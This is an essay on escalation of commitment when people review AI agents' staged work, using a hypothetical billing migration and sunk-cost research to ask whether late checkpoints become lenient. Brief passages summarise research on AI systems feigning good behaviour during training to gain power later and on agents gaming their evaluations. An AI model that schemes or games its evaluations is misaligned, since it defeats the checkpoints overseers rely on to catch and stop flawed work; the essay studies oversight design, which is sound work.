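# Escalation of commitment in late reviews of AI agent work

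## Late checkpoints and the claim that progress makes reviewers lenient

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, chiefly in people deciding whether to put more money into a disappointing project. It could also arise when people review the work of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. A company can assign a long project to a succession of agents and have a person review the work at set points, with authority to stop it. As work accumulates, the reviewer may become less willing to use that authority, and may approve a flaw at the last review that would have led them to stop the project near the start.

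### How agents share a long task

A single agent that works on a large request without a break is easily overloaded. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long everyday requests, therefore uses a planner to split the request into an ordered list of subtasks, so the model has one local objective at a time. Each later subtask starts with the accumulated state of the work, but not the full record of the steps that produced it.

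*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends defining each stage by a condition that the work must meet, such as a changed data model or a passing set of integration tests, rather than by a number of steps. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advises its customers to divide projects at points where the completed work has value of its own. This also helps anyone who later wants to stop, since the work done so far is still usable.

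A handoff is the point where one agent's finished stage passes to the next agent or session, which knows only what it receives. For *Handoff Debt* (2026), Dipesh KC and Anjila Budathoki interrupted coding agents partway through software tasks, at 181 handoff points, and had a successor resume from the frozen code and any notes that came with it. According to Brown (2026), in *The Handoff Problem*, successors with a note needed a median of 20 to 59% fewer steps than successors with only the code. Brown is a consultant building a product to carry such notes, so he has an interest in the problem being large. He also makes the plausible point that people who pick up an agent's work get the code and a closed ticket, and have to guess at the decisions behind them. Reviewers at a handoff are often in the same position.

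Some handoffs have a checkpoint, a review by someone with the authority to stop the project. Suppose a company divides the move of its billing system to a new database into ten stages. The first agent lists everything the old system does. The second designs the new data model, the third writes the scripts that copy the records across, and the fourth rewrites the code that reads and writes them. Stages 5 to 8 cover the invoicing rules, the customer pages, the reports and the automated tests. Stage 9 is a rehearsal with real records, and in stage 10 the company switches over and turns the old system off. A person reviews the work at handoff 4, before stage 5 begins, and again at handoff 8, before the rehearsal. The other seven handoffs have no human review.

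Migrations are ordinary work for agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on tasks the developers chose themselves, and two of the 19 chose a migration. Those sessions lasted about 40 minutes, however, and a ten-stage project with two formal reviews takes much longer.

### What the reviewer can do

Suppose the data model from stage 2 allows each customer only one currency, but some customers pay in two. Everything after stage 2 builds on this mistake. A reviewer who notices it has four choices.

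| Choice | What happens to the flaw | Work discarded at handoff 4 | Work discarded at handoff 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | It passes into the next stage | None | None |
| Order a repair | An agent or a person patches the finished work | The parts that the patch replaces | The parts that the patch replaces, now spread over more stages |
| Roll back to stage 1 | Agents redo the design without it | Stages 2 to 4 | Stages 2 to 8 |
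| End the project | It never reaches a customer | Stages 1 to 4, less anything useful elsewhere | Stages 1 to 8, less anything useful elsewhere |

Rolling back means returning to the last sound stage and redoing the work after it. Returning takes little effort in software, because version control keeps every earlier state of the code. The rework, meaning the stages that a rejection discards and that must be redone, grows in this case from three stages to seven between the two reviews. AWS describes tools that restart a workflow from the point of failure, so that finished steps don't have to be repeated when a step fails visibly. These tools help less when the flaw is in a stage that everyone thought was finished, because the later stages built on it and ran successfully.

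Repair is the hardest of the four to classify. Two of the seven activities that Park and colleagues identified in their developers' supervision, teaching the agent and fixing its work by hand, let a reviewer correct work without abandoning it. For a local fault, that is surely the right response. But a reviewer can also order a patch to avoid a rejection. If the patch adds a second currency to the invoices but leaves the data model unchanged, the reviewer has registered a concern, but the project is still on its old course. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) counts both ending a troubled project and redirecting it as ways out of escalation, because each reduces commitment to the earlier course. By that test, a repair is a way out only if it changes the project's course.

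### Why the power to stop matters for safety

The simplest way to keep an agent safe is to have a person approve each action before it happens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that this is not possible in long unattended runs, so developers must design oversight into the work at wider intervals. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a few developers of agent products described adding human verification in the middle of longer tasks so that users could steer the agent before it strayed too far. Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), recommends the same structure for safety, with verifiable subgoals, periodic checkpoints that re-examine the project's assumptions, and explicit rules for stopping. It acknowledges that these measures add to the cost of monitoring.

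Errors in a chain are worth the effort because even a small chance of failure at each stage adds up. *Benchmarking the Residual* defines an agent's chance of passing a stage on the condition that the required earlier stages are already complete. If that chance were 95% at each of ten stages, the whole chain would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10). This figure assumes that every stage starts from sound work. If a reviewer lets the one-currency data model through at handoff 8, stage 9 doesn't start from sound work, so the 95% no longer applies.

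A more ambitious argument treats short supervised stages as a substitute for one long autonomous run. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) is about the danger that an AI system might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later. Carlsmith thinks that training systems to pursue long-term goals makes this more likely, and he asks whether such training is necessary. His toy example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The person asks an AI system for the next step, judges the step, rewards it or not, and asks again. The system pursues only the reward for the current step. If the person can recognise good steps, even without being able to invent them, the steps can together reach a distant goal that the system isn't pursuing at any point. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that such a system may be best thought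 of as a series of distinct agents, each working over a very short span. He considers this arrangement "quite a bit safer" than building an AI with a long-horizon goal.

He himself lists reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check even one step at a time. Developers may not be able to give a system only short-term goals, or others may easily convert it into a long-term planner. Rivals who train systems for the long term may also outcompete developers who use the method. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a related idea, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and an overseer's approval guides the agent instead. The document cites experiments in which this prevented agents from gaming their evaluation over several steps, but it warns of reduced performance, since a crude version might produce agents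 that cannot plan ahead at all.

Both proposals concern how developers train a system, whereas a checkpoint governs a project already under way, but all three depend on the supervisor's verdict. Carlsmith's argument requires a supervisor who can recognise a bad step, and most of the debate has been about whether people can. Leniency at late checkpoints would make the safeguard fail in a different way. The reviewer at handoff 8 would see and understand the flaw but approve the work anyway, because rejecting it would throw away seven stages.

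If that happens regularly, the migration has only one working checkpoint, at handoff 4. Stages 5 to 10 then form a single run that nobody can stop, which is the long autonomous run that the staging was meant to replace. These stages are also the more dangerous part of the project, because they end with the company turning off the old system.

### The claim as a prediction

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of what has already been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, explain that economists regard this as an error because the money is gone whichever option a person picks, so only future costs and benefits can favour one option over another. Their best illustration is a 1981 United States Senate debate over the Tennessee-Tombigbee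 Waterway, an expensive, unfinished canal. Senator Sasser argued that ending the project "at this late stage of development" would waste the funds already invested. Arkes and Blumer allow that he may have had other motives, but they find it telling that he chose to make this argument in public.

Sasser's phrase combines sunk cost with the completion effect, which researchers have tried to separate. The completion effect is a greater tendency to continue because the project is nearly finished, regardless of how much has been spent. Keil and colleagues describe sunk cost as a push from the past and completion as a pull from the goal ahead. Software projects may be especially prone to the completion effect, because programmers' estimates of progress tend to climb steadily to 90% and then stay there, in some cases for half the life of the project. Escalation of commitment is the broader term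 for the behaviour that either effect can produce. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, treat sunk cost as only one of its drivers and note complaints that researchers have often confused sunk cost with the completion effect.

With these terms, the claim can be tested. If it is true, reviewers will approve the same flaw, with the same future costs, more often at a late checkpoint than at an early one. The evidence of the flaw must also be the same at both checkpoints. Keil and colleagues distinguish projects that continue because nobody passes on the bad news from projects that continue because the person in charge hears it and discounts it. The prediction concerns only the second kind. A tired reviewer who misses the currency problem at handoff 8 has made a detection error, which a better test suite might prevent.

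The condition about future costs is the hardest to meet, and simply counting approvals in the billing migration would not meet it. A rollback at handoff 8 means redoing seven stages, compared with three at handoff 4, and only two stages remain instead of six. Both differences favour approval even for a reviewer who ignores the past. A fairer test might compare handoff 8 of the ten-stage migration with handoff 2 of a four-stage one. Both have two stages left, and if the flaw is in the latest stage, both need one stage redone. If the cost of each stage and the value of the finished system are also equal, a reviewer who considers only the future should approve equally often in both. More approvals at handoff 8 would support the claim but would not identify the cause, because that project has both more completed work and a larger share complete (80% against 50%). To isolate sunk cost, an experimenter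 could keep the review at handoff 8 and tell some reviewers that the first eight stages cost $500 and others that they cost $50,000.

One could take any of three positions on late reviews. The first is that accumulated work sways reviewers, who approve late what they would have rejected early even when the future costs are equal. The second is that late approval is often correct, because high rework costs and little remaining work raise the approval threshold, the highest probability of a serious flaw at which approving is still the best choice. The third is that agent work is too easy to redo for anyone to protect it. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* conveys the attitude behind this third position when it advises people who dislike an agent's result to delete that copy of the agent and try again with a different prompt. Brown's report that a week's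 work can now arrive in an afternoon also lends the position some support.

There is little direct evidence for choosing among them. No published study appears to have shown reviewers the same flaw in agent work at an early and a late handoff while holding future costs equal. The classic experiments asked students about imaginary investments. A survey of auditors by Keil and colleagues suggests that 30 to 40% of information-systems projects escalate to some degree, but people built those projects over months or years, at human wages. Code review records can show how often people reject agents' work, but that rate alone doesn't show whether lateness affects their decisions. The reviewer's history is another complication, because *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) found that people who inherit a failing goal escalate less than people who set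 it, and the reviewer at handoff 8 may not have started any of the work.

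## The case that accumulated work sways late reviewers

In its strongest form, the argument that reviewers become lenient at late checkpoints applies even to careful reviewers. A reviewer who has estimated the currency risk correctly still approves the work at handoff 8, because rejecting it now hurts in a way that it did not at the start. This reluctance grows as work accumulates, so the last review is the weakest.

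Some people have counted on accumulated work to sway a late decision. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who explained in 1981 how new power stations would survive their opponents. The plan was to start construction before anyone noticed. By the time protesters challenged the licence, a million tons of steel and concrete would be in the ground, and "no one in their right mind will stop us". The authorities could still refuse, as a reviewer can at a checkpoint, but the executive expected them not to.

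The evidence for the position comes from people deciding about investments, most of them imaginary, so it bears on handoff 8 only by analogy.

### The aeroplane experiment

In the best-known experiment in this literature, Arkes and Blumer used a short questionnaire that asked students to imagine they were the president of an airline company and had invested $10 million in a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling such a plane, which was "much faster and far more economical". Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said the president should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the project.

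Another 60 students read a version in which the project had not begun. An employee suggested using the last $1 million of the research funds to develop the plane, and the same superior rival was already on sale. Only 10 students (17%) said yes. Both groups, 108 students in all, read the same bad news about the rival and faced roughly the same remaining cost. The experiment is relevant to handoff 8 because the students who chose to continue did so after reading about the problem.

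Arkes and Blumer noticed a weakness in this comparison: students might reasonably expect a plane developed for $1 million to be worse than one that had already received $10 million. They therefore ran the second version again with a proposed budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But the students with no sunk cost now had to spend ten times as much as the students who were finishing a plane, which is a good reason to refuse. The higher budget could have lowered approval by as much as the prospect of a better plane raised it. Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of past spending, but the gap of 69 percentage points is large enough that past spending could still explain much of it.

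Arkes and Blumer also tried a version in which students judged someone else's project, a plane being built by a firm called Acme Airlines. In this version, 37 of 58 students (64%) would finish the plane, and 2 of 37 (5%) would start it. Students were less willing to finish the plane than when they were asked to imagine being president, but the gap between the groups was still 58 percentage points.

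One possible explanation is that people with money in a project believe it is more likely to succeed. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100, those with a sunk cost gave an average of 41 and those without one gave 34. If that optimism were the cause, a company could correct it by giving reviewers an accurate estimate of the risk.

Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested this on 148 students. Half of them read that the marketing department, which had a record of accurate estimates, put the chance of success at 34%. With this information, the students' own estimates were nearly the same with a sunk cost (37%) as without one (35%), but their decisions still differed widely.

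| Version of the aeroplane story | Would invest, with a sunk cost | Would invest, without one |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate supplied | 24 of 37 (65%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Chance of success given as 34% | 26 of 37 (70%) | 11 of 38 (29%) |

In a second experiment, Arkes and Hutzel varied the order of the questions. Students who estimated the plane's chances after deciding whether to invest gave higher figures than students who estimated first, which suggests that the optimism is at least partly a justification for a choice already made. This is evidence that belief inertia, the habit of reading new evidence too favourably because one already thought well of the project, does not fully explain the aeroplane result. For the migration, it implies that a correct figure for the currency risk would not by itself make the reviewer at handoff 8 as strict as one at the start. It also implies that a risk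 assessment written after the verdict deserves less trust than one written before it.

### Reluctance to waste

Arkes and Blumer attribute the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. Stopping a project means admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and spending more helps people keep believing that it was well spent. They cite Staw (1976), who found that business students put more into a failing investment when they felt responsible for it.

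The reviewer at handoff 8 would reason that stages 2 to 8 count as progress until the verdict. A rollback would turn those seven stages into waste, and the reviewer would be on record as having ordered it. If the reviewer approves, the stages still count as progress at least until the rehearsal with real records. The rehearsal may expose the same flaw when it takes more work to fix, but the loss will then seem to come from a discovery rather than from a decision to throw work away.

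The cleanest evidence for this mechanism comes from a study in which students imagined buying a television dinner on sale for $3 and then an identical one for $5 because they were expecting a friend. The friend cancelled after both dinners were hot, so the students had to eat one and discard the other. The choice had no future consequences, yet 21 of 89 students chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. So some people avoid discarding the costlier item even when this gains them nothing, but most of the students (66) had no preference, which is the answer an economist would recommend.

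A story about a printing company is closer to a rollback. In one version the owner has just spent $200,000 on new delivery trucks, and in the other on a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers a much better press for $10,000. Of the students who read the truck version, 49 of 64 (77%) would take the offer, compared with 43 of 81 (53%) who read the press version. Buying a second press would make the first look like a waste. Here the reluctance led people to refuse a cheap improvement, and it could do the same at handoff 8. Agents might be able to produce a better data model quickly and cheaply, but accepting it would mean conceding that the company's existing one was a mistake.

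If appearances matter this much, how a company describes its early work should affect its reviewers. They should find it easier to approve a rollback if the company had called the first data model a prototype than if it had called it finished, even if the rework were identical.

The mechanism has been replicated, though with weaker effects. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996, using 659 online participants and a plan reviewed before they collected the data. Two of the three scenarios again showed that people avoid choices that look wasteful. In the scenario about whether to continue a tent project, the effect fell from 0.23 in the original to 0.09, on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. In a scenario about a tax program, it fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

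Some of the original evidence also has a simpler explanation. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips fell on the same weekend. More than half (33 of 61) chose Michigan, as if to avoid wasting the larger sum. But 44 of 86 other students also chose Michigan when they imagined winning a free trip and learned that the Michigan trip was worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Sunk cost cannot explain their choice, because they had paid for neither trip. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better holiday, even though the story said they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

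*To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) makes the same objection to Arkes and Blumer's field experiment. A university theatre randomly sold season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, and full-price buyers used more of them in the first half of the season (4.1 on average, against 3.3 in each discount group). They may have attended more because the higher price suggested better plays. Similarly, a reviewer at a checkpoint might take a large computing bill as a sign that the agents tested their work thoroughly. That reviewer would also approve more often after heavy spending, but because of a mistaken inference about quality rather than reluctance to waste.

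### A sure loss against a gamble

A second explanation of the effect comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each further loss also hurts less, so going from a $40,000 loss to a $50,000 loss feels less bad than losing the first $10,000.

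The economist Richard Thaler applied this to sunk costs in 1980, and Arkes and Blumer adopted his explanation. A person who has not yet invested is at the reference point, but once an investment has gone badly, they are far into losses, where a further loss adds little pain and a recovery would bring great relief. Stopping makes the loss certain, whereas continuing is a gamble that might cancel it. Arkes and Blumer mention a consistent finding from 1956, that bets on long shots at racetracks were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

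An invented example shows how much this could change a verdict at handoff 8. Each of the ten stages costs $5,000, so the company has spent $40,000 and would have to spend $10,000 more to finish. The finished system is worth $50,000 if it works and nothing if the flaw proves fatal, and the reviewer can only approve the work or end the project. A gain of x thousand dollars feels like √x and a loss of x thousand feels like −2√x, which gives the curve roughly the shape prospect theory requires.

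| How the reviewer counts | End the project | Approve, and it works | Approve, and it fails | Chance of success needed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars, from this point on | 0 | +40 | −10 | 20% |
| In feelings, with no earlier loss | 0 | √40 = 6.3 | −2√10 = −6.3 | 50% |
| In feelings, still carrying the $40,000 | −2√40 = −12.6 | 0 | −2√50 = −14.1 | 11% |

The first row gives the approval threshold. If approval requires only a 20% chance of success, it is the best choice until the probability of a fatal flaw exceeds 80%. A reviewer who still feels the $40,000 as a loss would keep approving until that probability reached 89%. If offered the last two stages as a new investment, the same reviewer would refuse once the probability passed 50%.

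Prospect theory therefore predicts a large difference between reviewers with and without an earlier loss, but only part of that difference is an error at the late review. In this example, dislike of losses makes the fresh reviewer too strict. Most of the shift from 50% to 89% corrects this, and only the last nine points go past the correct threshold of 80%. The same could be true of the aeroplane experiment, since the low rate of investment among students with no sunk cost is not necessarily the right rate.

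Adding a rollback as a third option changes the figures, but the reviewer still errs toward approval. Redoing stages 2 to 8 and then finishing would cost $45,000 for a system worth $50,000. If the second attempt is certain to work, a reviewer who compares expected dollar returns should roll back unless the current version has at least a 30% chance of success. A reviewer who still counts the $40,000 already spent as a loss would accept a 16% chance, because a rollback means a certain $35,000 loss overall, while approval might let the company break even.

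Under the theory, people also give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, so a sure loss feels worse than its size alone would suggest. This makes approval even more appealing, since the flaw might turn out not to matter.

This explanation applies only under two conditions. First, the reviewer must still experience the past spending as a loss they have yet to recover. Someone who has written it off, or who never regarded it as theirs, judges the next step without counting that loss. Second, continuing must offer some hope of recovery. If the currency flaw were certain to break the billing system, continuing would offer none, and prospect theory would predict rejection. Reluctance to waste could still influence the reviewer, perhaps leading them to order one more patch.

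### How large the effect is

The effect is usually smaller than in the aeroplane experiment. Roth and colleagues combined studies published between 1976 and 2013 in a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale. Their scale was Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At a d of 0.50, about 69% of people with a sunk cost are more inclined to continue than the average person without one, compared with 50% at a d of zero.

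Across 100 effect sizes, Roth and colleagues found an average d of 0.50. They distinguish decisions about whether to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about whether to put more resources into an unfinished project, which is the kind a reviewer makes at a checkpoint. The average was 0.58 for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

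The aeroplane result corresponds to a d of roughly 2. If 17% of people would approve a project with no sunk cost, an effect of 0.44 would raise the share to about 30%, compared with 85% in the aeroplane result. That would still seriously weaken the safeguard, since nearly twice as many flawed projects would pass. But the checkpoint at handoff 8 would work most of the time. The strongest version of the position, that the late review no longer stops anything, requires a larger effect.

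Roth and colleagues also found that the effect on decisions to continue was larger when more time had passed since the first investment. They suggest that people may count the elapsed time as an investment too, and companies usually keep spending while a project runs. In decisions to use something, the effect faded with time, as it did for the theatre audience in the second half of the season. If agents complete the migration in a week, handoff 8 comes only days after the first payment, and the reviewer faces little of this extra pressure. The reviewer would face more of it on a project that waits months for approvals and outside suppliers.

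Knowledge of economics appears to offer little protection. In Arkes and Blumer's study, students who had learned about sunk costs that term chose the more expensive ski trip about as often as students who had never studied economics, although the ski question is a doubtful measure for the reason given above. Roth and colleagues also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decisions. But for decisions to continue a project, they had only three samples of non-students familiar with such decisions, the group to which reviewers of a billing migration would usually belong.

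Some evidence comes from closer to software. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large effect. These were also laboratory experiments, and participants knew the projects only from descriptions.

Experiments with real money have given the position less support. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sold participants a ticket to a paid counting task at a randomly set price of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Participants knew the possible prices in advance, so none could take a high price as a sign of quality. The study had 1,806 participants, enough to detect effects that earlier studies would have missed. Raising the price by $2 made people work 1.1 minutes longer on a task that lasted about 14 minutes, an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations. The same researchers varied how long YouTube viewers had to wait before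 skipping an advertisement and found no overall effect on the time they spent with the video.

Both of those experiments concern using something already paid for. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, studied a decision more like a checkpoint, in which participants made an initial investment and then chose whether to continue with a second. They did not find the standard bias. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who had paid more at the start were, if anything, less committed. Roth and colleagues mention a computer treasure hunt by Friedman and colleagues (2007) in which most players, when deciding whether to keep digging on an island, ignored what they had spent to reach it. They also cite Heath (1995) for evidence that sunk costs can reduce commitment when people keep a mental budget.

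These results make it hard to maintain that past spending sways everyone who decides about a project, but they are weaker evidence against a narrower claim about reviewers in organisations. The reviewer at handoff 8 has to explain the discarded stages to a manager and perhaps to the people who supervised them, whereas a player in a treasure hunt answers to nobody. If the effect comes from the wish not to appear wasteful, private decisions with one's own money are a poor test of it. Nobody has yet shown that the effect is larger in front of such an audience, so this is a reason to keep the question open, not evidence that accumulated work sways late reviewers.

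In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed the many proposed determinants of escalation and compared the theories behind them. *The psychology of project termination*, which draws on that review, singles out sunk cost, self-justification and project completion as the three that researchers have studied in much more detail than the rest, though this attention doesn't show that their effects are stronger.

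### Money spent or nearness to the end

The aeroplane was 90% paid for and 90% built, so a student who wanted to finish it might have been thinking of the $10 million already spent or of how little work was left. Garland (1990), in *Throwing Good Money After Bad*, found that people's willingness to put more money into a project rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent. This result is ambiguous in the same way, since a project that has used 90% of its budget is normally close to finished.

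In two experiments reported in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource-Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) told people both how much had been spent on a project and how nearly complete it was. They varied the two independently, so that a costly project could be far from finished and a cheap one almost done. They concluded that completion may dominate any effect of the money spent. Other researchers, including Boehne and Paese (2000), who set out to provide a strong test of the completion hypothesis, have also objected to confusing the two.

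*Too Close to Quit* (1998), by the same two researchers, repeated the work with more experienced participants: bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found "overwhelming support" for the importance of completion and no sign of a typical sunk-cost effect. The bank managers matter most here because deciding whether to put more money into a project resembles their ordinary work.

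Their explanation is goal substitution. People start a project for a further purpose, such as profit, but finishing it gradually becomes the purpose as the work advances. The company began the billing migration to send correct invoices from a better database, but by handoff 8 everyone may be working towards the switch-over date. The reviewer then asks whether the flaw will prevent the switch, and the answer is no, because the one-currency data model will run perfectly well on the day. That leaves open whether the invoices will be correct, which was the reason for the project.

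This account doesn't assume that the reviewer feels any loss. It could apply to a reviewer who knows nothing about the budget, as long as they know how much of the plan remains.

Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, argued against choosing between the two explanations. In the responses of 340 participants, money spent and completion had separate effects. The effect of money spent was nonlinear and also depended on how complete the project was. These results conflict with the finding from the bank managers that sunk cost had no typical effect, and suggest that the pressure from a late, expensive project may be greater than the pressure from its cost or its lateness separately.

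*Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue* (Dredge, Delgado and colleagues, 2018), a small study presented as a conference poster, tested time spent instead of money. It varied both time spent and degree of completion, and its main finding was that neither had a significant effect, though decisions were more closely related to completion than to time spent. On balance, experiments that separate completion from money spent give more support to completion, and the dispute is mostly about whether money has any additional effect.

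People's desire to finish a project may also be weak for much of the project. He and Mittal (2007), in *The Effect Of Decision Risk And Project Stage On Escalation Of Commitment*, report two experiments in which the decision's risk affected people most when the project was about half complete. Their explanation is that people commit resources at the start partly to learn more about the project, and near the end because they want to complete it. In the middle both motives are weak, so people pay more attention to the risk.

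If the same holds for agent work, leniency would not rise steadily with each handoff. In the ten-stage migration, the review at handoff 4 comes near the point where people respond best to bad news, while the review at handoff 8 comes as the wish to finish is growing. The review at handoff 4 would then be stricter even if the amount spent had no influence. A review at handoff 1 might also be lenient, because the reviewer is curious to see whether the migration can work. A company that compared only its first and last reviews could find little difference and wrongly conclude that progress had no effect.

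How complete a project is may affect what the reviewer is told as well as what the reviewer decides. The three studies in *The Consequences of Completion* linked high completion both to further investment and to a willingness to conceal negative information. An engineer who supervises the agents and knows about the currency problem might therefore be less forthcoming about it at handoff 8 than at handoff 4. The reviewer would then approve the work because they hadn't been told about the problem.

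### What each answer predicts for agent work

Human teams have usually spent heavily by the time they near the end of a project. With agents, a company might reach stage 8 of a migration after spending very little, so the risk of escalation at a late checkpoint depends on whether spending or nearness to the end sways the reviewer.

| Project under review | If only money spent matters | If only nearness to the end matters | If each adds to the other |
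|---|---|---|---|
| 80% complete, $50,000 spent | Lenient | Lenient | Most lenient |
| 80% complete, $500 spent | Strict | Lenient | Somewhat lenient |
| 20% complete, $50,000 spent | Lenient | Strict | Somewhat lenient |
| 20% complete, $500 spent | Strict | Strict | Strict |

The second row describes much agent work. If the absolute amount of money spent sways late reviewers, falling costs should make them stricter, and the problem may shrink even if companies don't change how they run reviews. If nearness to the end sways them, lower costs won't help, and the reviewer of a $500 migration at handoff 8 is under the same pressure as the reviewer of a $50,000 one.

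Garland measured spending as a share of the budget. If people respond to that share rather than the total amount, spending $400 of a $500 budget could sway a reviewer as much as spending $40,000 of a $50,000 budget, and low prices would again make no difference.

If the completion account is right, the way agents present their work should also affect approval. The number of subtasks in a planner's list is partly arbitrary. The same unfinished migration could appear as eight stages out of ten, or as eight out of sixteen if the plan also counted six months of corrections and support after the switch-over. The flaw, the money spent and the cost of finishing would be the same in both descriptions. A reviewer swayed by completion should approve more often on seeing the first description, whereas a reviewer swayed only by the money spent should treat the two alike.

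## The case that approving late is often the right decision

A reviewer who ignores past spending can still have good reason to approve more often at handoff 8 than at handoff 4. The money spent on the finished stages is gone whatever the verdict, but if the reviewer rolls the project back, the company has to pay for some of those stages again. Economists count that second payment like any other future cost.

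### What a rollback costs at each review

Suppose each stage of the billing migration costs $10,000. A sound system is worth $150,000 to the company, and a flawed one costs it $50,000 in refunds and corrections. This time the reviewer suspects that stage 3, the scripts that copy the records across, drops some customers' credit balances, and gives this probability p. The later stages wouldn't reveal the flaw, but rolling back to the end of stage 2 and redoing the work would certainly remove it.

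At handoff 4, six stages remain, so finishing costs 60 (this and all later figures for the migration are in thousands of dollars). Approving brings in 150 with probability 1 − p and loses 50 with probability p, so the expected return is 150(1 − p) − 50p − 60, or 90 − 200p. After a rollback, the company must pay for stages 3 to 10, which leaves 150 − 80 = 70. Approving is therefore better if p is below 0.10.

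At handoff 8, only two stages remain, and approving returns 130 − 200p. A rollback still returns 70, because the company must again pay for stages 3 to 10. Approving is now better if p is below 0.30.

| | Handoff 4 | Handoff 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return from approving | 90 − 200p | 130 − 200p |
| Expected return from rolling back | 70 | 70 |
| Rework cost | 20 (stages 3 and 4) | 60 (stages 3 to 8) |
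| Approval threshold | 10% | 30% |

Stages that nobody has started yet cost the same after either verdict, so they don't affect the decision. The reviewer only needs to compare the rework cost with the expected loss from approving a flawed system. That loss is 200p, where p is the probability that the system is flawed and 200 is the difference in value between a sound system (+150) and a flawed one (−50). Approving is better whenever p is below the rework cost divided by 200.

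Past spending and the amount of work left don't appear in this rule. Being nearly finished is a good reason not to end a project altogether, but not a reason to prefer approval to a rollback. The threshold rises with the amount of work the company would have to redo, not with lateness by itself. If the suspected flaw were in stage 8, a rollback at handoff 8 would cost only 10, and the reviewer should reject the work at any probability above 5%. The same threshold applies at handoff 4 to a flaw in stage 4.

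At handoff 8, a forward-looking reviewer and one swayed by accumulated work are both lenient about an old flaw. We can tell them apart by how they treat a flaw from the latest stage, which needs little rework. Only the reviewer swayed by accumulated work is lenient about that flaw too.

The example's assumption that the second attempt will be sound favours rejection. If the redone work had a 5% chance of an equally serious flaw, a rollback would return 60 instead of 70, and the threshold at handoff 8 would rise to 35%.

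### Higher approval rates without bias

Suppose a company has 500 such migrations, each with a suspected flaw in stage 3. They fall into five groups of 100, in which the probability that the flaw is real is 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, respectively. On average, 125 of the 500 flaws are real. A reviewer who follows the rule approves only the first group (20% of the migrations) at handoff 4, but approves the first three groups (60%) at handoff 8, even though the suspicions are the same.

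A threefold rise in approvals is therefore compatible with perfect judgement. To find bias, the company would have to look at the two groups above the threshold. Approving a project with a 35% chance of a flaw at handoff 8 returns 60 when a rollback would return 70, so the mistake is fairly small. At 45%, approving returns 30 less than a rollback.

A late checkpoint can let through many more flawed systems than an early one, even when every approval is the best decision available. The reviewer at handoff 4 stops 120 of the 125 real flaws and lets 5 through, while the reviewer at handoff 8 stops 80 and lets 45 through. Training people to ignore sunk costs would not help with these 45 projects, because nobody made an error in approving them.

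### What the experiments leave out

The arithmetic shows what a sensible reviewer could do, but it isn't evidence of what reviewers actually do. It is mainly useful for criticizing experiments that treat continuing as a mistake without establishing that it was one.

Northcraft and Wolf raised this objection in 1984. According to the summary in *The critical point* (Meyer, 2013), they argued that most psychological studies of sunk cost gave people the costs of a troubled project but not its revenues, so what looked like throwing good money after bad might have been a good investment. They proposed a life-cycle model, which follows a project's finances from start to finish. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a long essay sceptical of the supposed bias, quotes a passage giving their main conclusion that continuing after a financial setback can be rational, depending on the project's stage and the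 size of the setback.

Suppose the migration has no flaw, but a cheap commercial billing service comes on the market and cuts the value of the company's own system from 150 to 50. At handoff 4, the company would have to spend another 60 to get something worth 50, so it should stop. At handoff 8, it would have to spend only 20, so it should finish. The finished project will have cost 100 and returned 50, and an outsider who compared those totals would call it escalation.

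The objection has some force against the aeroplane experiment, since the students weren't told what the finished plane would earn. If a few buyers would pay $2 million for it, the 85% who chose to finish were right. But the objection doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since the students with no sunk cost faced the same cost to finish and the same rival.

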